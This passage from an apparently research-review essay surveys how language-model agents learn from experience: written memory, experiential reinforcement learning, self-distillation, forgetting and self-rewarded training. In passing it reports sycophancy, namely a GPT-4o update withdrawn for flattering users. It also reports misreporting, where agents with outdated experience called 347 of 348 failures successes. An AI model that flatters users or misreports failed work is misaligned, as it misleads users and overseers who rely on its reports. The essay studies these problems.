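| Retraining on logged use | Users who rate answers, or graders the developer chooses | Changed weights in a new version | When the developer releases that version |

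### Written memory

*Reflexion* (2023), an agent design that saves lessons from failed attempts, is an early example of written memory. One model attempts the task, a second scores the attempt, and a third writes the lesson.

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team at Tencent, replaces GRPO's weight updates with a shared list of written lessons. The model attempts each problem five times, and a checker scores the attempts. If some are right and some wrong, the model compares them and writes down what made the difference. It adds this lesson to the list, or uses it to revise or delete an earlier one.

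DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus made three passes through 100 mathematics problems, at a cost of about $18, and the resulting list raised its accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 67.9% to 73.3%. With a list of the same size that the model wrote without practising, its accuracy was 67.3%, so the practice mattered. When the team withheld the correct answers and the model had to work out which of its attempts were right, its accuracy rose only to 68.9%.

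Most tasks outside mathematics have no answer key, so *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to judge the outcome. After each task, the model reads the record of the agent's actions and decides whether the agent succeeded. It writes down strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and software retrieves the relevant ones for later tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, this raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

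These gains are somewhat surprising, since models tend to overrate their finished work. Suppose an agent succeeds at 40% of its tasks and, when judging its own results, accepts 90% of its successes and 40% of its failures. Out of 100 tasks, it would record 36 real successes and 24 failures as successes, so 40% of the strategies it saved would come from failed attempts. These strategies can still help, because a failed attempt may contain many correct steps, but some would include the mistake that caused the failure.

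### Notes about the task or about the model?

Published memory systems mostly store facts about tasks, such as "the export button is in the second menu", rather than facts about the model's competence, such as "I misread date filters about a third of the time". *RSIAgent* (2026) describes an agent that explores an application before starting its task and fills its memory with editing manuals, verification procedures and records of failures. In one case, twelve files grew from about 110 to 317 kilobytes during practice. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps a file of successes and failures for each tool. This is closer to a record of competence, but the file is meant to store lessons about using the tool.

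A warning such as "check date filters twice" implies that mistakes happen there and could make an agent more careful, but it does not give the agent a success rate to report. Benchmarks seldom require agents to report one. *PAST-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can remember a fact, repeat a procedure, look something up at the right moment and replace outdated information. None of these tasks requires an agent to predict its own success.

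*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a design that records an agent's competence. For each family of tasks, it keeps a Beta distribution, which in the simplest case amounts to a count of successes and failures. If both counts start at one and the agent then succeeds at six tasks and fails at two, its estimated success rate is 7 out of 10. Only verified outcomes change this estimate. The overall assessment also uses several other inputs, including the model's stated confidence.

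An ordinary program can do this arithmetic, and the model needs no privileged access to benefit from it. Memory systems probably leave it out because their benchmarks score finished tasks, not accurate forecasts. The count would go out of date whenever the developer replaced the model, so the program would have to keep a separate count for each version.

### When past success misleads

Remembering an old success can leave an agent worse off than having no experience. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built simple calendar, task-list and mail services, then changed one detail of a service without telling the agent. In one case, they renamed the calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". The calendar still accepted requests with the old name but ignored that field, so it stored a meeting without participants.

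In some tests, the documentation gave only the range of a value, such as a priority from 1 to 4, without indicating which end was highest. Agents with no experience of the service succeeded in 63% of these tasks, because their default guess was sometimes right. Agents whose earlier success was still valid always succeeded, while those whose success predated the change succeeded in only 23%. Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26–49% of tasks, compared with 88–100% for agents with no experience.

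Agents with experience had largely stopped checking the documentation. At most 6% searched it before acting, whether or not their experience was out of date. When the documentation was complete, they reported 347 of their 348 failures as successes. An agent that judged its own work and saved its judgments could record such failures as further evidence that the old method works.

Xu and colleagues found the problem in every form of memory they tested, including files and saved skills. Announcing that the service had changed barely helped. Checking the stored result after each action helped, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. Agents also copied a checking step if one appeared in their history, which suggests a useful note should include the check along with the method.

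Memory may also hurt models that are already good at a task. *REM* (2026) tested five models on software repairs and found that written notes from experience raised the success rates of the three weaker models by 1 to 4 percentage points but lowered those of the two strongest by 2 to 9. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Most of these figures come from a single run per model, so the overall pattern is more informative than any one figure. The paper attributes the drop to the notes displacing reasoning that would have found the fault unaided.

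An agent also has to consult its notes. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) found that agents free to decide when to search their memory often went whole sessions without searching it.

### One round of training on experience

Training can make a lesson available without a note or a search. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, combine written reflection with weight updates. One of their tasks is Frozen Lake, a game in which the model crosses a small grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The prompt does not explain the symbols, so the model has to discover what each one means. A round of training could go like this:

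1. The model attempts the game and steps on a square marked "H". The game reports that it fell into a hole and gives a reward of 0.
2. The model reads its attempt, the result and any useful reflections from earlier games. It then writes a new reflection, such as "avoid squares marked H".
3. With this reflection in its context, the model tries again and reaches the goal, for a reward of 1.
4. The reflection gets the same reward as the second attempt. Because the attempt succeeded, the program also saves the reflection for later rounds.
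5. GRPO updates the weights using both attempts and the reflection.
6. The program removes the reflection from the prompt and trains the model to produce the successful second attempt from the original task alone.

The model should then avoid such holes on its first try. In step 2 it sees its own score, which it never sees in ordinary GRPO. Training on the final example preserves the skill, but nothing in that example indicates that the model failed first.

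The table gives the average reward after training. In the last column, the model still had a second attempt, but instead of writing a reflection, it saw its first attempt and a general instruction to improve.

| Task and model | Ordinary reinforcement | Full method | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
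| Sokoban, Olmo3-7B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Frozen Lake, Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, Olmo3-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The full method did best in all six cases. Its largest gain was on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where Qwen improved by 0.81. Without reflection, Qwen still improved by 0.53, so much of the benefit came from a second try with feedback. In the two games, the model is rewarded only for complete success and isn't told the rules, which makes them especially hard for ordinary reinforcement learning.

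Saving reflections between games mattered less. Removing the saved reflections made no difference in two of the six cases and raised Olmo's Sokoban score from 0.20 to 0.24. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model may have kept using early, inaccurate reflections.

### Finding the mistake in hindsight

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, train a model on its first attempt without needing a second. The model writes a program, say, and gets an error message back. The training software then runs the same model over the same attempt, this time with the feedback in its context, and compares the probabilities of each token:

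advantage of a token = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

In one example, the model writes code that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". Suppose that reading this feedback lowers the model's probability for the "+ 1" that includes n from 80% to 10%. The advantage of that token is then log(0.1 / 0.8), or about −2.1, while a token whose probability doesn't change gets 0. GRPO would give every token in the attempt the same penalty. Here, the outside feedback shows that something is wrong, and the model's own reading of it determines which tokens are penalized.

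On competitive programming problems, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The method depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback well. Smaller Qwen3 models did little better with it than with GRPO, and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse.

Here too, the model was more likely to repeat earlier mistakes when they were in its context. Before training, when the prompt for a corrected answer included the original attempt along with the feedback and a solution, the new program produced the same output as the old one 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the original attempt was left out.

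*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without scores. The model plays a game, reads messages such as "you hit a wall", and writes notes. It is then trained to respond without the notes as it would have responded with them. On Sokoban, Qwen3-4B won 7.5% of games at first, 18.2% with the notes in its context and 21.4% after training. When raw records of the games replaced the notes, it won 7.8% after training. The model is prompted to write notes on the game's rules and winning strategies, not on how often it wins, so training again stores knowledge of the task in the weights.

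### What new lessons overwrite

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training data. The model read a passage and listed some of its implications. A program then fine-tuned the model on the list and tested it on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again. Reinforcement learning favoured the lists that led to better scores, so the model learned from its results to write better lists. Accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passage alone, 39.7% with the model's first lists and 47.0% after reinforcement learning. However, weight updates can also damage earlier learning.

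The test questions came from an existing dataset, so the model did not judge its own success. As it trained on one new passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. *STABLE* (2025) attributes this decline to accepting updates without checking whether they do harm, and proposes testing each one first.

Training on a model's own attempts seems to cause less forgetting than imitation does. When Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on programming with their method, its average score on other tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4. The average fell to 41.8 with GRPO and to 41.4 with supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had written with the help of feedback. Even with their method, the creative writing score fell more, from 13.7 to 11.1. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a similar method with demonstrations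 instead of the model's own results, and report that one model learned several skills in turn without losing the earlier ones.

These tests of forgetting measure task performance, so they don't show whether a model that has lost a skill also lowers its estimate of that skill. The evidence on self-assessment after training gives little reason to expect that it does.

### Rewarding agreement and confidence

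A model can also train without any outside feedback, if the reward is its own confidence or the agreement among its answers. But it may then learn to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving the same wrong answer seven times and the right answer once. The table shows the weight that GRPO would give each attempt.

| Attempt | With a correct checker | With a reward for matching the majority |
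|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven wrong ones | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| The right one | +2.65 | −2.65 |

The weights are the same size with opposite signs, so the only right attempt gets by far the strongest penalty. If training continues until all eight attempts give the wrong answer, output consistency rises from 88% to 100%, and the question no longer provides any signal that could reverse the error.

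Such a reward can still raise average accuracy. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, giving its most common answer to each question seven times out of eight. If that answer is right on 70 questions, and the model gives the right answer to the other 30 only in the remaining eighth of attempts, its accuracy is 65%. Training it to always give its most common answer would raise accuracy to 70%. But its overconfidence, measured as consistency minus accuracy, would grow from 22.5 to 30 points, and it would lose the right answers it occasionally gave to the other 30 questions. If its most common answer were right on fewer than half of the questions, the same training would lower accuracy.

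van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, tested a reward based on confidence. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the likeliest and second-likeliest tokens, averaged over the answer. For each question, the model wrote ten solutions, and software ranked them by confidence. A reward model learned this ranking and then guided PPO, an older reinforcement method.

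| Accuracy on GSM8K | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.7% | 85.6% |
| Most confident of ten solutions, no training | 58.5% | 89.2% |
| After training with PPO | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| After training directly on the ranking | 50.7% | 84.7% |

PPO gave the model about the same accuracy on its first answer as it would have got by writing ten solutions and keeping the most confident one. This is useful because one answer takes less compute than ten, but the gain looks more like better selection than new ability. Training directly on the ranking, with a method called DPO, lowered accuracy. The paper also reports improved calibration, but on its two arithmetic tests PPO reduced the Qwen model's calibration error by only 1 to 2 points and slightly increased Gemma's.

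These rewards should work best where a model's confidence is already a good guide to its accuracy. Zweiger and colleagues make the related point that a model's current ability to evaluate answers limits what it can gain from them. The rewards will probably work worst on unfamiliar subjects, where a model's confidence tends to follow how consistent its answers are, whether or not they are right.

Training could also collapse, because a model that answered "0" to every problem would get the maximum reward for agreement. Penalties for drifting from the original model make this less likely, and so does a fixed judge. In van Niekerk and colleagues' method, the original model produced the ranking, so the standard could not deteriorate during training.

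Hübotter and colleagues tested a training method based on feedback rather than a reward for agreement. When the current model always served as its own teacher, training eventually broke down, and accuracy never exceeded about 36%. Accuracy reached 49% with a frozen teacher and 51% with one that improved during training but stayed close to the original.

### Retraining on logged use

Developers have records of far more real tasks than any of these experiments used, but how they use those records is only partly public. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, and explained that training had included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company behind the coding tool Cursor said it retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit based on whether users accepted its suggestions, and released new versions several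 times a day.

Both cases use people's reactions as a stand-in for success. Someone may approve of a wrong answer because it is pleasant, or accept a line of code and find a fault in it a week later. A model trained on such records could learn what users like without learning when its output is correct.

Dong and colleagues present their method as a way to learn from deployment, and it addresses two practical problems. Developers usually cannot rerun a task on a user's computer, and users rarely provide a numerical score. But the experiments used two text games, one on a nine-square grid, so they don't show what developers do. Developers have published little about how they judge success in logged conversations or how much of a new model's improvement comes from those conversations. No developer seems to have described using logged outcomes to correct a model's estimate of its own ability.

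### Which routes run without a person starting them?

Among the published systems of late 2026, written memory is the method that most clearly works without human involvement. Once installed, the software can save lessons after every task without further instructions. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, finishing a task triggers a model call that sorts the agent's notes into general knowledge and lessons about particular tools. The agent in *RSIAgent* also generates its own practice before the real task.

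Weight updates can repeat automatically too, but in the published experiments researchers chose the tasks and the source of feedback, started the run and decided when to stop. Cursor's frequent retraining comes closest to a continuous loop in a commercial product, though the company's engineers built and control it. Zweiger and colleagues suggest, as a direction for future work, a model that decides partway through its reasoning to update its own weights. Their own system updates its weights only when the training program triggers an update.
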